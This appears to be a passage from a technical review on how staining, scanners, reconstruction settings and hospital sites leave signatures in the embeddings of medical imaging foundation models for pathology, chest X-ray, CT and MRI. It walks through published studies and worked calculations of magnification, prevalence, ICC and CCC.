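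Even in PLISM's raw colors, whether staining conditions or scanners differ more depends on the color property measured. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* reports that the contrast in hue between the two dyes varied about twice as much between staining conditions as between scanners, but that the intensity of each dye varied slightly more between scanners.

Chai and colleagues also tested how the scanner affects diagnosis. They scanned eight slides per tumor type on all three scanners, trained a separate classifier on each scanner's images, and tested all three classifiers on other images from the Aperio scanner. With UNI2-h and TITAN, accuracy remained high whichever scanner the training images came from. With CONCHv1.5, Virchow and PRISM, accuracy dropped noticeably when the training images came from a scanner other than the Aperio.

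This ranking differs from that of Thiringer and colleagues, who found CONCHv1.5 among the most robust encoders and UNI2-h among those whose embeddings moved farthest. The tasks may explain part of the difference. Finding one patient's slide among 384 breast cancers depends on small differences in tissue, which a scanner shift can easily outweigh. Fourteen tumor types differ more, so the same shift may do less harm. The difference in tasks does not explain why CONCHv1.5 did worse in the sarcoma study, but the results of a classifier trained on eight slides per type could depend heavily on which slides were chosen.

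In a third experiment, the sarcoma team took classifiers trained on slides from one laboratory and tested them on 813 slides stained in many hospitals, all scanned on Aperio machines. Accuracy averaged over the tumor types fell from 0.93 to 0.87 with TITAN, from 0.94 to 0.84 with UNI2-h and from 0.91 to 0.74 with CONCHv1.5. Adding 121 slides from multiple hospitals to the training set significantly improved results for UNI2-h and CONCHv1.5, but not for TITAN, Virchow or PRISM. The two test sets contain different patients, so the drop may also reflect harder cases or differences in fixation and cutting.

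### Simulated staining with 306 models

*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* changes the stain digitally to avoid differences in patients and sections. Its software estimates how much hematoxylin and eosin each pixel contains, then recolors the slide to match a reference condition from PLISM. The researchers simulated weak and strong staining, and dyes with similar and distinct hues.

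They applied these conditions to slides from 738 patients with colorectal cancer and tested 306 models that predict microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. Six were already public. The team trained the other 300 on TCGA slides, 100 each for UNI2-h, H-Optimus-1 and Virchow2, with different random starting points and selections of training data.

On the original slides, the AUROC ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. The gap between each model's best and worst AUROC across the original and simulated conditions ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. Models with a higher original AUROC tended to have a slightly smaller gap, but the correlation was only −0.28, so choosing the most accurate model does not ensure robustness to staining. Strong staining gave the best AUROC for 127 models, and dyes with similar hues caused the largest single loss, 7.8%.

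Models built on the same encoder varied in robustness, and one of the public models was among the best in both accuracy and robustness even though it used the older encoder CTransPath. Models built on UNI2-h and H-Optimus-1 were more robust than those built on Virchow2, although Virchow2 had ranked above UNI2-h on PathoROB. The trained classifiers may have learned to ignore embedding directions affected by the stain, while these directions still affect PathoROB's scores.

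The small gaps for many models fit with the stable AUROC that Thiringer and colleagues found across scanners. But even a model with a gap of 0.007 could need a different cutoff for each laboratory.

### Consecutive sections and untested steps

Consecutive sections are a good substitute for identical tissue only if the tissue changes little from one to the next. Balan and Larson (2025), in *Reproducibility of digital pathology features*, examined three sections from each of 50 samples of normal prostate tissue. They stained all the sections in one batch and scanned them with the same settings on one type of scanner, so the remaining differences came mostly from the tissue and the cutting. They then compared the tile embeddings of two sections using the Wasserstein distance, which is 0 if the two sets of embeddings have the same distribution.

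Sections from the same sample were closer than unrelated ones, but not by much. For UNI, the median distance was 1.18 within a sample and 1.55 between samples, and for H-Optimus-0 the medians were 1.28 and 1.75. The within-sample and between-sample ranges overlapped heavily for every encoder. Normal prostate tissue looks similar from one patient to another, which probably accounts for some of the overlap.

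The sections in this study were about 50 micrometers apart, farther than neighboring sections in a typical series, and embeddings differed more between sections 105 micrometers apart. The first and last of the sarcoma study's 30 sections, each 4 micrometers thick, were about 116 micrometers apart, so some of the variation between its laboratories may come from the tissue. Retrieval on PLISM is sensitive even to small changes in the tissue, because a cell nucleus is often less than 10 micrometers across and the next section may cut it differently or miss it.

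Rescanning avoids this problem because the section stays the same, but this also means it can't measure the effects of fixation or cutting. Digital recoloring leaves these out too, along with differences in focus, sharpness and compression. A laboratory would have to divide fresh tissue into pieces and fix each one differently to isolate the effect of fixation, and cut neighboring sections at different settings to isolate the effect of thickness. An encoder that performs well on PLISM and SCORPION may therefore still carry a strong site signature from steps before staining.

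## Hospital and equipment signatures in chest X-ray embeddings

Studies of chest X-rays mostly compare images of different patients, because taking a second X-ray of the same patient means more radiation exposure. This makes it harder to separate the effect of the equipment from differences between the patients. Glass slides don't have this limitation, since a laboratory can rescan the same slide repeatedly.

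### What marks a chest X-ray

Besides the detector and the manufacturer's software, the type of machine affects the image because it changes the patient's position. With a fixed machine, the patient usually stands with the chest against the detector and the beam enters through the back, which gives a posteroanterior (PA) view. For patients who cannot stand, staff wheel a portable machine to the bed and place the detector behind their back, so the beam enters from the front and gives an anteroposterior (AP) view.

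The view changes the apparent size of the heart, which lies toward the front of the chest. The heart's shadow on the detector is larger than the heart itself by a factor of

magnification = D / (D − h),

where D is the distance from the X-ray source to the detector and h is the distance from the heart to the detector. Suppose D is 180 cm for a fixed machine and the heart is 8 cm from the detector. The magnification is then 1.05. For a portable machine with D at 100 cm and the heart 16 cm from the detector, it is 1.19, so the same heart looks about 14% wider.

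*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) lists other marks, including text stamped on the image, breathing tubes, chest drains and pacemakers. It also points to the conversion of hospital files into public datasets, where each dataset's creators shrink the images and adjust the contrast in their own way, usually without documenting the settings.

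The encoder's preprocessing can remove some of these marks. RAD-DINO is a chest X-ray encoder built with a version of DINOv2 and about 834,000 public images, according to *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025). *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that RAD-DINO's standard preprocessing scales the shorter side to 518 pixels and keeps only the central square. This can cut off a marker near the edge of an oblong image, but it leaves the detector's contrast in place.

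### Telling public datasets apart

Much of the research uses four public datasets: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and PadChest from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to identify an X-ray's dataset from a square at the center of the image. The four datasets contributed equal numbers of images, so random guessing would be 25% accurate. The networks were 99.4% accurate with a square 128 pixels wide and 73.0% accurate with one 8 pixels wide, which is about a thousandth of the image. With the 8-pixel square, they could tell MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from the other two datasets with 99.6% accuracy.

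Text in the corners can't explain this, because the central squares exclude it. Differences in contrast adjustment are a more likely cause, since they affect every part of an image, but the experiment did not test them separately.

Rafferty and Rajan trained a network on whole images from the same four datasets. They used only PA views, so the network could not rely on some datasets having more bedside images than others. It identified the source dataset for at least 99.9% of the images from MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, and 89.7% of those from CheXpert. Always guessing MIMIC-CXR, the largest dataset, would have been right about 35% of the time. Patient ages also differed, with 62.6% of patients over 65 in PadChest and 11.9% in ChestX-ray14. But both datasets include patients of all ages, so age alone could not explain such high accuracy.

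The networks in these two experiments were trained to recognize the source. Compton and colleagues also examined networks trained only to recognize disease, using one or two of the datasets. They took the embeddings from the layer before the output and trained linear classifiers to name the hospital, with separate classifiers for images with and without the disease. These classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, even when distinguishing hospitals whose images had not been used to train the network. The same embeddings gave only 70% to 80% accuracy for the disease.

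### Manufacturer and institution in foundation model embeddings

In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested 18 public encoders on 20,000 images from 13,721 patients in ReXGradient-160K. This dataset covers 79 sites in three US health systems and records the equipment used. They trained linear probes on 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest. The table shows the average accuracy over the 18 encoders.

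| Target | Classes | Always guessing the largest class | Probe on embeddings | Probe on similarities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 15 | 0.319 | 0.857 | 0.631 |
| Institution | 37 | 0.203 | 0.466 | 0.283 |

Always guessing the largest class is a better baseline than guessing at random because the classes are so unequal. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time for the manufacturer and 2.7% for the institution. Compared with always guessing the largest class, the probes made 79% fewer errors for the manufacturer and 33% fewer for the institution. Institutions may be harder to identify because several use the same manufacturer's equipment and some supplied few images (the minimum for training was 20).

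For the last column, the team replaced each embedding with its cosine similarities to 1,024 reference X-rays. The lower accuracy suggests that part of the signature lies in directions that contribute little to cosine similarity, as it does in some pathology encoders.

Encoders can evidently pick up the manufacturer without training on chest X-rays. Seven of the 18 were pathology encoders, and several others had learned from everyday photographs. Only RAD-DINO and TorchXRayVision specialized in chest X-rays, so the averages are a poor guide to any one encoder a hospital might choose. The team shrank every image to 224 × 224 pixels beforehand, which removes fine noise and sharpening. The manufacturer may therefore be even easier to identify at full resolution. Some of the accuracy may come from differences between the institutions' patients.

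### Do encoders agree on which X-rays are alike?

The same team compared which X-rays different encoders place close together. For each of 2,500 X-rays from six datasets, they found the ten nearest neighbors in two encoders and counted how many were the same. Averaged over all pairs of encoders, the overlap was 9.1%. An encoder with random weights shared 3.6% of its neighbors with the others.

Some X-rays had more overlap than others, and the team measured how much of this variation different factors explained.

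| Factor | Share explained alone | Share explained beyond the other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | 0.483 | 0.138 |
| View | 0.359 | 0.017 |
| Sex and age | 0.154 | 0.014 |
| Findings | 0.104 | 0.007 |

Agreement between encoders therefore depends more on the dataset and view than on the findings, but this does not mean that the dataset accounts for half of what an embedding contains. The highest overlap, 33.4%, was for a Vietnamese dataset of children's X-rays, which supplied only 38 of the 2,500 images. If two encoders both separated these images from the rest, and each image's ten neighbors were random choices from the other 37, the encoders would agree on 27% of neighbors on average. Most of the overlap could come from children's chests looking different from adults', whatever the equipment.

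The view's share is also hard to interpret. The two Vietnamese datasets record no view, and the analysis treats a missing view as a separate category, so this variable partly identifies the dataset. Overlap differed little between the two known views, at 6.9% for AP images and 10.2% for PA images. The manufacturer had no detectable effect on agreement, although the probes could identify the manufacturer.

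Nearest neighbors also did not match clinical judgment. A radiologist looked at 300 sets of three X-rays and chose which of two was clinically more similar to the third. The encoders made the same choice 43% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. The task was hard for people too, and a second radiologist agreed with the first on 73 of 100 sets. The experiment did not test whether hospital signatures caused the mismatch, but the results are a reason to be cautious about using these embeddings to search for similar cases.

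### How a portable machine comes to predict disease

Hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray room, so the type of machine can help predict disease. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays on portable machines and 1,000 on fixed ones, and fluid around the lungs appears in 400 of the portable images and 100 of the fixed ones. A classifier that could recognize only the machine type, and called every portable image positive and every fixed image negative, would correctly label 80% of the images with fluid and 60% of those without it. Its AUROC would be 0.70.

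This link exists within a single hospital, so a random test split contains it too, and a probe that predicts the hospital cannot detect it. The classifier would start to fail if the hospital began using portable machines for routine checks on healthier patients. Reporting results separately for each type of machine exposes the problem, because the classifier would have an AUROC of 0.5 within both the portable images and the fixed images. Developers can also try to remove the machine's trace from the embeddings by orthogonalization.

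### Why a second hospital's data can lower accuracy

A similar link can arise when developers combine data from different hospitals. Compton and colleagues trained disease classifiers on one dataset, then on that dataset plus a second, and tested both versions on images from the two hospitals. They grouped the test images by hospital and presence of the disease, and reported the lowest accuracy among the four groups. Adding the second dataset lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the added images came from one of the test hospitals.

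Pneumonia is labeled in 6.8% of 243,000 images in MIMIC-CXR, but only 1.3% of 113,000 in ChestX-ray14. When the datasets are combined, 92% of the pneumonia images come from MIMIC-CXR, compared with 67% of the other images. A network trained on both can easily recognize which dataset an image comes from, so it can reduce its training error by predicting a higher probability of pneumonia for MIMIC-CXR images and a lower one for ChestX-ray14 images.

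Suppose an NIH patient's X-ray shows signs in the lungs that multiply the odds of pneumonia by 30. A network trained only on MIMIC-CXR applies this factor to that dataset's odds of 0.073 and gets 2.2, a probability of 69%. A network trained on both datasets identifies the image as coming from NIH and applies the factor to the NIH odds of 0.013. It gets 0.40, or 28%, and misses the pneumonia at a cutoff of 50%. If it used the combined rate for both datasets instead, it would get 62% and detect the pneumonia.

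Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone would be right for MIMIC-CXR patients with pneumonia and NIH patients without it, but wrong for the other two groups. In 37 of the 47 comparisons with a loss, accuracy rose for the first two groups and fell for the other two, which is good evidence that the networks were using the hospital.

Average accuracy can still improve, as Zech and colleagues found when they trained on data from two hospital systems. The lower starting odds are correct for NIH patients as a whole, as long as pneumonia remains as rare there. But they make the model more likely to miss pneumonia in the NIH patients who have it.

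Some of the loss may come from the cutoff rather than the hospital shortcut. Adding a dataset with few sick patients can lower the predicted probabilities at both hospitals, even if the network's predictions don't depend on where an image came from. Median worst-group accuracy was 0.16 for pneumonia and 0.36 for an enlarged heart, so many classifiers were far from usable at their original cutoff.

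The team also tried balancing the two datasets by removing images without the disease from the one with the lower prevalence until the prevalences matched. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 comparisons, but only 33 of those 45 classifiers beat the one trained on a single hospital. Balancing also raises the overall share of sick patients, so the improvement does not show how much of the original loss came from the shortcut.

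### Text in the corner

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched a network trained on everyday photographs for an attention head that responds to text stamped on X-rays. An attention head sets how much weight each part of an image gets at one step of the calculation. In 62% of 200 COVID-19 X-rays and 79% of 200 NIH images, one head gave the top-left corner more than twice as much attention as the center. When they painted over the corner in the COVID-19 images, attention to the lungs rose by about half in the affected images and did not change in the others.

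They then disabled the head in a chest X-ray classifier. Its prediction changed for 4.9% of the images with corner text and 5.2% of the others, so the head had no special influence on the images with text. Disabling three heads changed more predictions, but again no more often in the images with text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. The results are equally consistent with a classifier that makes little use of the text. A more direct test would be to paint over the text and check whether the diagnosis changes. The researchers did paint over it, but they measured only the effect on attention.

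### Evidence on individual encoders

There is less evidence about particular chest X-ray encoders than about those in pathology. Shin, Marshall and Komorowski (2025) compared Google's CXR Foundation with Microsoft's MedImageInsight in *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets*. For fluid around the lungs, the AUROC on MIMIC-CXR was 0.941 for CXR Foundation and 0.958 for MedImageInsight, and on ChestX-ray14 it was 0.901 for both. The team trained and tested the classifiers separately within each dataset, so the scores do not show how either encoder performs at a new hospital, although the team concluded that both generalize well.

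Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested transfer between hospitals. They trained classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, using similarities to reference X-rays, and applied them to five other datasets. Averaged over the 18 encoders, the AUROC fell by 0.077 on CheXpert, 0.040 on ChestX-ray14 and 0.151 on children's X-rays. It did not change significantly on PadChest or on X-rays of Vietnamese adults. RAD-DINO was among the four encoders that held up best on four of the five datasets.

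That result is less reassuring than it looks, because RAD-DINO's encoder was trained on images from CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest as well as MIMIC-CXR, and only the classifiers had not been trained on data from those other hospitals. Differences in labeling also affect such comparisons. When a radiologist checked the datasets' labels, agreement ranged from 63% for ChestX-ray14 to 86% for the dataset of Vietnamese adults.

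Rafferty and Rajan found much larger drops in performance with ordinary networks. One trained on MIMIC-CXR had an AUROC of 0.879 on that dataset but 0.490 on PadChest, no better than guessing. The difference between the two studies may not be due to foundation models, because another ordinary network trained on MIMIC-CXR reached 0.841 on PadChest, and the studies used different radiographic findings and image processing.

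Other work on these encoders addresses different questions. For example, *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) uses images from NIH, MIMIC-CXR and Emory University, but it examines the loss of small-lesion signal rather than hospital signatures. Tests comparable to PathoROB or PLISM are hard to find for RAD-DINO, CXR Foundation and MedImageInsight. ReXGradient-160K could support such a test without new X-rays because it records the manufacturer and includes a report for every study. Researchers could train a disease classifier on one manufacturer's images and test it on another's, keeping the mix of findings, views and ages the same.

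## Scanner and reconstruction signatures in CT and MRI embeddings

A CT scanner records raw X-ray measurements, and software then computes an image from them, so a hospital can make several versions of one scan without exposing the patient to more radiation. This allows matched comparisons that are impractical with chest X-rays. The National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), a US study, contains 203,099 image series from 73,116 examinations because it used multiple reconstruction settings (Claessens, 2026). MRI uses no X-rays, so researchers can scan the same volunteers on several machines, but sending volunteers between hospitals is slow and expensive.

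### How the settings change a CT image

A sharp reconstruction kernel strengthens edges, fine texture and noise in the image, while a smooth kernel weakens them. Soliman tested a lung-nodule detector on pairs of NLST images that differed only in the kernel. Changing the kernel altered the measured diameters enough to move 8 of 155 nodules into a different size category, and doctors use these categories to plan follow-up.

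Slice thickness affects CT values because each pixel shows the average of the tissue through the full thickness of the slice. Suppose a nodule 3 mm across has a CT value of 0 and the surrounding lung has a value of −850. A 1 mm slice through the middle of the nodule shows its true value. A 5 mm slice also includes 2 mm of lung, so the value falls to (3 × 0 + 2 × −850)/5 = −340.

The noise in a CT image is roughly proportional to 1/√dose, so a tenth of the dose gives about three times the noise. Noise raises some pixel values and lowers others, so the average brightness of a region barely changes. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives this as the reason a nodule detector performed about as well at lower doses but worse with 5 mm slices.

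Contrast timing is the delay between injecting an iodine dye and scanning. The dye brightens the arteries first and the liver later, so the same liver looks different in scans taken half a minute apart. Software cannot change the timing afterwards, and none of the encoder tests below varied it for the same patient.

In routine data, these settings often change together. *RIQE* (2026) describes a public collection in which all 50 chest scans from Siemens machines have a sharper kernel and 1.5 mm slices, and all 50 abdominal scans have a smoother kernel and 5 mm slices. A probe that separated the two groups could be using the kernel, the slice thickness or the organ. The settings can also be linked to disease, because screening of mostly healthy people uses low doses and the work-up of a known tumor usually does not.

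### Testing an encoder with six versions of each scan

Park, Yadav and colleagues, in *Evaluating the robustness of features generated by a foundation model*, separated the effects of reconstruction kernel and slice thickness. They reconstructed each of 59 lung screening scans with three kernels (smooth, medium and sharp) and two slice thicknesses (1 and 2 mm). The encoder, from *Foundation model for cancer imaging biomarkers*, was trained by self-supervision on 11,467 lesions. It turns a 50 mm cube around a nodule into 4,096 numbers.

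For comparison, the team computed 92 radiomic features with the software PyRadiomics. Radiomic features are measurements that people designed by hand, such as the average brightness of a nodule or the coarseness of its texture. The team compared every feature's values in each version with its values in the version with the medium kernel and 1 mm slices, using the concordance correlation coefficient:

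CCC = 2·cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²].

The coefficient equals 1 only if every nodule has the same value in both versions. A constant shift between versions doesn't change an ordinary correlation, but it lowers this coefficient by increasing the last term in the denominator.

| Measure | Foundation model | Radiomic features |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average CCC | 0.937 (smooth, 2 mm) | 0.674 (sharp, 1 mm) |
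| Highest average CCC | 0.984 (sharp, 1 mm) | 0.843 (medium, 2 mm) |
| Features with CCC of at least 0.9 | 85.7% to 100% | 38.5% to 59.3% |

The foundation model's features were much more stable in every version. But the kernel can still leave a signature in the embedding when each feature has a high CCC. Suppose a sharp kernel raises every feature by 0.2 standard deviations and changes nothing else. Each feature then has a CCC of 0.98. If the features are independent, the average of 400 of them has a standard deviation a twentieth as large, so the same shift moves the average by four standard deviations, and a cutoff halfway between the two kernels would identify the kernel correctly 98% of the time. Real features are correlated, which weakens this effect, and a probe for the kernel would show how much remains.

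In *Evaluating the robustness of features generated by a foundation model from CT*, Aberle, Hsu and colleagues (2025) also used the features to predict which nodules were cancer. They report that the foundation model did well compared with radiomics, but that performance was inconsistent across the six versions. Some of this inconsistency may be chance, because only 7 of the 56 nodules with a known outcome were cancers, and ranking one cancer differently could change the AUROC by up to 0.14.

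### Why radiomic results do not carry over

Much of what researchers know about the effects of CT settings comes from studies of radiomic features. Slice thickness usually affects the stability of these features most. In *Impact of CT acquisition settings on the stability of radiomic features*, only 97 of 1,394 features stayed reasonably stable when the thickness changed. *Robustness of radiomics within photon-counting detector CT* found that features from this newer type of scanner were also sensitive to thickness but fairly robust to dose and kernel.

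These results would have poorly predicted the behavior of the encoder that Park and colleagues tested. The sharp kernel disturbed their radiomic features most and the foundation model's features least. One likely reason is that many radiomic features directly measure fine texture, which a sharp kernel changes. *Radiomics in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes texture features as highly sensitive to noise and resolution, and simple brightness and shape measurements as more repeatable.

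Networks trained for a single task provide further indirect evidence. *Exploring the impact of acquisition and reconstruction parameters* applied the same six combinations of kernel and thickness to 169 scans and found that risk scores from Sybil, a network that predicts lung cancer, varied with the combination. This variation shows that learned features can be sensitive to reconstruction, but not how a classifier built on a general-purpose encoder would behave.

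### One phantom, 13 scanners and five doses

Dose is harder to test on patients, because a real comparison requires extra scans. *Impact of CT dose on AI performance* (Martín Asiain, Amirian and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by scanning a phantom, an artificial body part printed in iodine ink on paper from a real patient's scan. Its liver contains two cysts, a metastasis, a hemangioma (a benign blood-vessel tumor) and two regions of normal tissue. Eight Swiss institutions scanned it on 13 machines at five doses, from 1 to 14 mGy (a unit of radiation dose), almost always ten times per setting.

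The team tested CT-FM, a foundation model trained on 148,000 CT scans; SwinUNETR, an encoder trained on 5,050 scans; a small convolutional network; and radiomic features. They measured how stable the features were across doses with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), where 1 means perfect consistency. SwinUNETR scored 0.95, CT-FM 0.93, and the small network and radiomic features both 0.84. The team then trained classifiers to predict the dose from each set of features, with chance accuracy at about 20%. CT-FM's features gave the highest accuracy, 65%, and SwinUNETR's the lowest, 38%.

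CT-FM's features can score as stable across doses and still reveal the dose, because this version of the ICC ignores any shift that is the same for all images. If a low dose raised a feature by one unit in every scan, the ICC would still be 1, but the dose would be easy to identify from the feature. A strong scanner signature can also raise the dose-stability score, because the ICC increases with variation between objects, and the calculation treats each combination of scanner, region, reconstruction and repetition as a separate object.

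The published values also describe the average of five doses rather than a single scan. The standard conversion for k measurements is

single-scan ICC = ICC / [k − (k − 1) × ICC].

With k = 5, this gives about 0.74 for CT-FM and 0.50 for the radiomic features. These values are approximate because the conversion should be applied to each feature before averaging, but CT-FM still has the advantage.

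CT-FM still separated the types of liver tissue despite the dose signature, even at doses absent from the classifier's training data. The dose probably affects directions in the embedding that matter little for tissue type. A classifier could still use those directions as a shortcut if dose and diagnosis were linked in its training data. The phantom experiment did not test this possibility.

CT-FM's training method should discourage such signatures. *Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography* (Pai, Hadzic and colleagues, 2025) adapted SimCLR so that the network learns to tell a patch of a scan from other patches of the same scan. These patches share one scanner, kernel and dose setting, so recognizing the settings does not help the network tell them apart. The dose was still readable from the embeddings, perhaps because noise affects a network's output whether or not training rewards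 detecting it.

### The manufacturer's signature

Amirian, Bach and colleagues (2025) studied the same phantom earlier in *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization*, keeping the dose at 10 mGy to isolate the effect of the scanner. They did not include CT-FM. On two-dimensional maps of a single cyst, the radiomic features, the small network's features and SwinUNETR's features all clustered by manufacturer. Within one scanner, they also clustered by reconstruction method. Patient differences cannot explain these clusters because every image showed the same phantom.

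The team then trained classifiers to recognize the four tissue types and tested them on a scanner that had supplied no training images.

| Features | Trained on 1 scanner | Trained on 12 scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Radiomic | 0.920 | 0.986 |
| Small network | 0.949 | 0.998 |
| SwinUNETR | 0.819 | 0.985 |

Training on more scanners nearly eliminated the errors, but the task was easy because the test and training patches came from the same places in the same phantom, so the classifiers did not have to recognize another person's liver.

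Radiomic features were the most stable in this study and among the least stable in the dose study. Noise probably explains much of the difference. Amirian and colleagues used one fairly high dose and averaged each feature over repeated scans, which reduces random noise. The dose study compared scans between 1 and 14 mGy, a range over which noise changes almost fourfold.

### Repeat scans and other CT encoders

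Pai and colleagues also tested CT-FM on RIDER, a collection in which patients had two CT scans. They report that matching patches from the two scans had highly similar embeddings, and attribute the exceptions to errors in aligning the scans. As with rescanned slides, high similarity is hard to interpret without a comparison with unrelated patches.

Evaluations of other CT encoders have concentrated on diagnosis. *Big, Bright, or Invisible* (Chevli, Brandt et al., 2026) compared ten frozen encoders on three groups of chest scans, and *Health AI Developer Foundations* (2024) tested Google's CT Foundation on seven tasks, such as detecting bleeding in the brain. *Virtual-Eyes* (Hoq, 2026), which varied image preprocessing rather than scanner settings, found that Merlin, an encoder trained on CT scans and medical records, transferred poorly to lung cancer prediction on NLST scans. Matched kernel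 or dose tests are hard to find for Merlin, CT Foundation and CT-CLIP, another encoder trained on scans and reports, so these encoders may not share CT-FM's stability.

### How the settings change an MRI image

An MRI scanner aligns hydrogen nuclei in a magnetic field, disturbs them with radio pulses and records the signal they emit. For a basic type of scan called spin echo, the brightness of a tissue is approximately

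S = g × ρ × (1 − e^(−TR/T1)) × e^(−TE/T2).

Here ρ is the density of hydrogen, T1 is the time over which the tissue recovers from a pulse, and T2 is the time over which it loses its signal. By choosing the sequence, the operator sets TR, the time between pulses, and TE, the delay before recording.

A stronger magnetic field lengthens T1. If T1 rises from 800 to 1,000 milliseconds while TR stays at 500, the middle term falls from 0.46 to 0.39, and the tissue looks about 15% darker relative to tissue whose T1 did not change. The receiving coil picks up nearby tissue more strongly, which adds gradual shading across the image. The factor g combines the coil's sensitivity with the scanner's amplification. It has no standard value, so MRI brightness has no fixed scale. Dividing by an image's average brightness removes a constant g, but not the shading or the changes in contrast between tissues.

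### Site and diagnosis in brain activity embeddings

In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested two frozen foundation models for functional MRI, which records changes in blood oxygen. BrainLM averages the signal within 424 brain regions and learns to fill in hidden parts of the recordings. SwiFT processes the whole brain volume over time and learns by comparing views, as SimCLR does.

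The researchers compared the embeddings with functional network connectivity, a conventional set of features that measures the correlation between the signals in each pair of regions. They reduced all three kinds of features to 20 principal components and trained classifiers to predict either the site or the diagnosis. The datasets were FBIRN (schizophrenia, 321 people, 7 sites), ADHD-200 (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, 760 people, 9 sites or batches) and ABIDE I (autism, 1,029 people, 17 sites). The table gives the percent accuracy of logistic regression and of always guessing the largest group.

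| Dataset and target | Largest group | BrainLM | SwiFT | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBIRN, site | 19 | 54.6 | 44.3 | 34.0 |
| FBIRN, diagnosis | 51 | 48.5 | 64.9 | 74.2 |
| ADHD-200, site | 28 | 93.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| ADHD-200, diagnosis | 64 | 65.4 | 70.2 | 66.2 |
| ABIDE I, site | 17 | 84.5 | 88.7 | 67.3 |
| ABIDE I, diagnosis | 52 | 52.1 | 47.9 | 64.1 |

The site was easier to identify from either foundation model's embeddings than from the conventional features. The embeddings were also worse at predicting schizophrenia and autism, and for autism they did no better than chance.

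Guessing each site's more common diagnosis would be right for 67% of the ADHD-200 dataset, partly because two sites, Pittsburgh and Washington University, supplied only healthy participants. BrainLM's diagnosis accuracy of 65.4% therefore provides no evidence that its embeddings reflect ADHD, and SwiFT's 70.2% provides little.

Tao and colleagues also report statistics implying that site accounts for about 93% of the total squared distance between BrainLM embeddings in FBIRN, compared with 11% for SwiFT and 3% for connectivity. Yet the probe identified the correct site from BrainLM embeddings for only 55% of people. The likely reason is that Site 3, which used a General Electric scanner and an unusual spiral recording method, lies far from the others, while the remaining sites overlap and are hard to tell apart.

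Age differed sharply between the ADHD-200 sites, but adjusting for age and sex barely changed the clusters. Peking University scanned three batches of children with identical equipment and settings, but the third batch still formed its own visible cluster.

In another experiment, the team combined healthy children from one Peking batch with ADHD patients from the Kennedy Krieger Institute (KKI) in Baltimore, and classifiers separated the two groups with 100% accuracy. With SwiFT, diagnosis within each site was only 77% and 72% accurate, about what always guessing "healthy" would achieve. Classifiers also perfectly distinguished healthy children at one site from those at the other, so the scanner or another site difference probably produced the 100% score. The researchers did not test this directly by reversing the pairing at test time, with healthy children from KKI and ADHD patients from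 Peking, as Kömen and colleagues did with tumor slides.

### What ComBat changes

The team then applied ComBat, a statistical method that adjusts each feature's average and spread to match across sites. The table shows the accuracy (%) of predicting site on ADHD-200 with logistic regression and with a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries.

| Features | Linear, before | Linear, after | Curved, before | Curved, after |
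|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 73.7 | 19.7 | 69.3 | 34.6 |
| BrainLM | 93.9 | 27.2 | 89.9 | 64.0 |
| SwiFT | 88.6 | 31.1 | 85.1 | 52.2 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that site accuracy fell less for the embeddings than for connectivity. On ADHD-200, this holds only for the nonlinear classifier, whose accuracy fell by 26 percentage points for BrainLM, 33 for SwiFT and 35 for connectivity. The linear classifier's accuracy fell more for the embeddings than for connectivity, and ended close to the 28% that always guessing the largest site would give.

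The contrast between the linear and nonlinear classifiers suggests that ComBat leaves site differences in how features vary together. Once every site has the same average for each feature, a linear classifier has little to use, but a curved boundary can still exploit these differences. A linear probe alone would have missed the site signature that remained in BrainLM's embeddings after ComBat. On the other two datasets, the nonlinear classifier's site accuracy even rose, from 50.5% to 53.6% on FBIRN and from 60.8% to 67.0% on ABIDE I.

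Diagnosis accuracy changed little in most tests, and the team describes it as essentially unaffected. Many of the scores were already near chance, however, so they had little room to fall. The main exception was SwiFT on ADHD-200, where linear accuracy fell from 70.2% to 60.1%. Part of that drop may come from losing the link between site and diagnosis.

ComBat also weakened the relationship between the embeddings and measurements of brain activity. On ADHD-200, BrainLM's embeddings explained 28.5% of the variation in the strength of each region's slow signals before ComBat and 11.5% afterwards. For connectivity, the share fell from 17.9% to 0.4%. Tao and colleagues attribute the higher original values mainly to the scanner. Because participants' ages also differed between sites, ComBat may have removed some biological variation.

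### Structural MRI and traveling subjects

These results may not apply to structural MRI, which shows anatomy rather than activity. *A Benchmark of (MRI-) Foundation Models to Predict IDH Mutational Status* (2026) compares several structural MRI encoders, including BrainIAC, trained on 32,000 brain scans, and BrainDINO, trained on 6.6 million slices. It measures how well they predict a mutation in brain tumors, not their scanner signatures.

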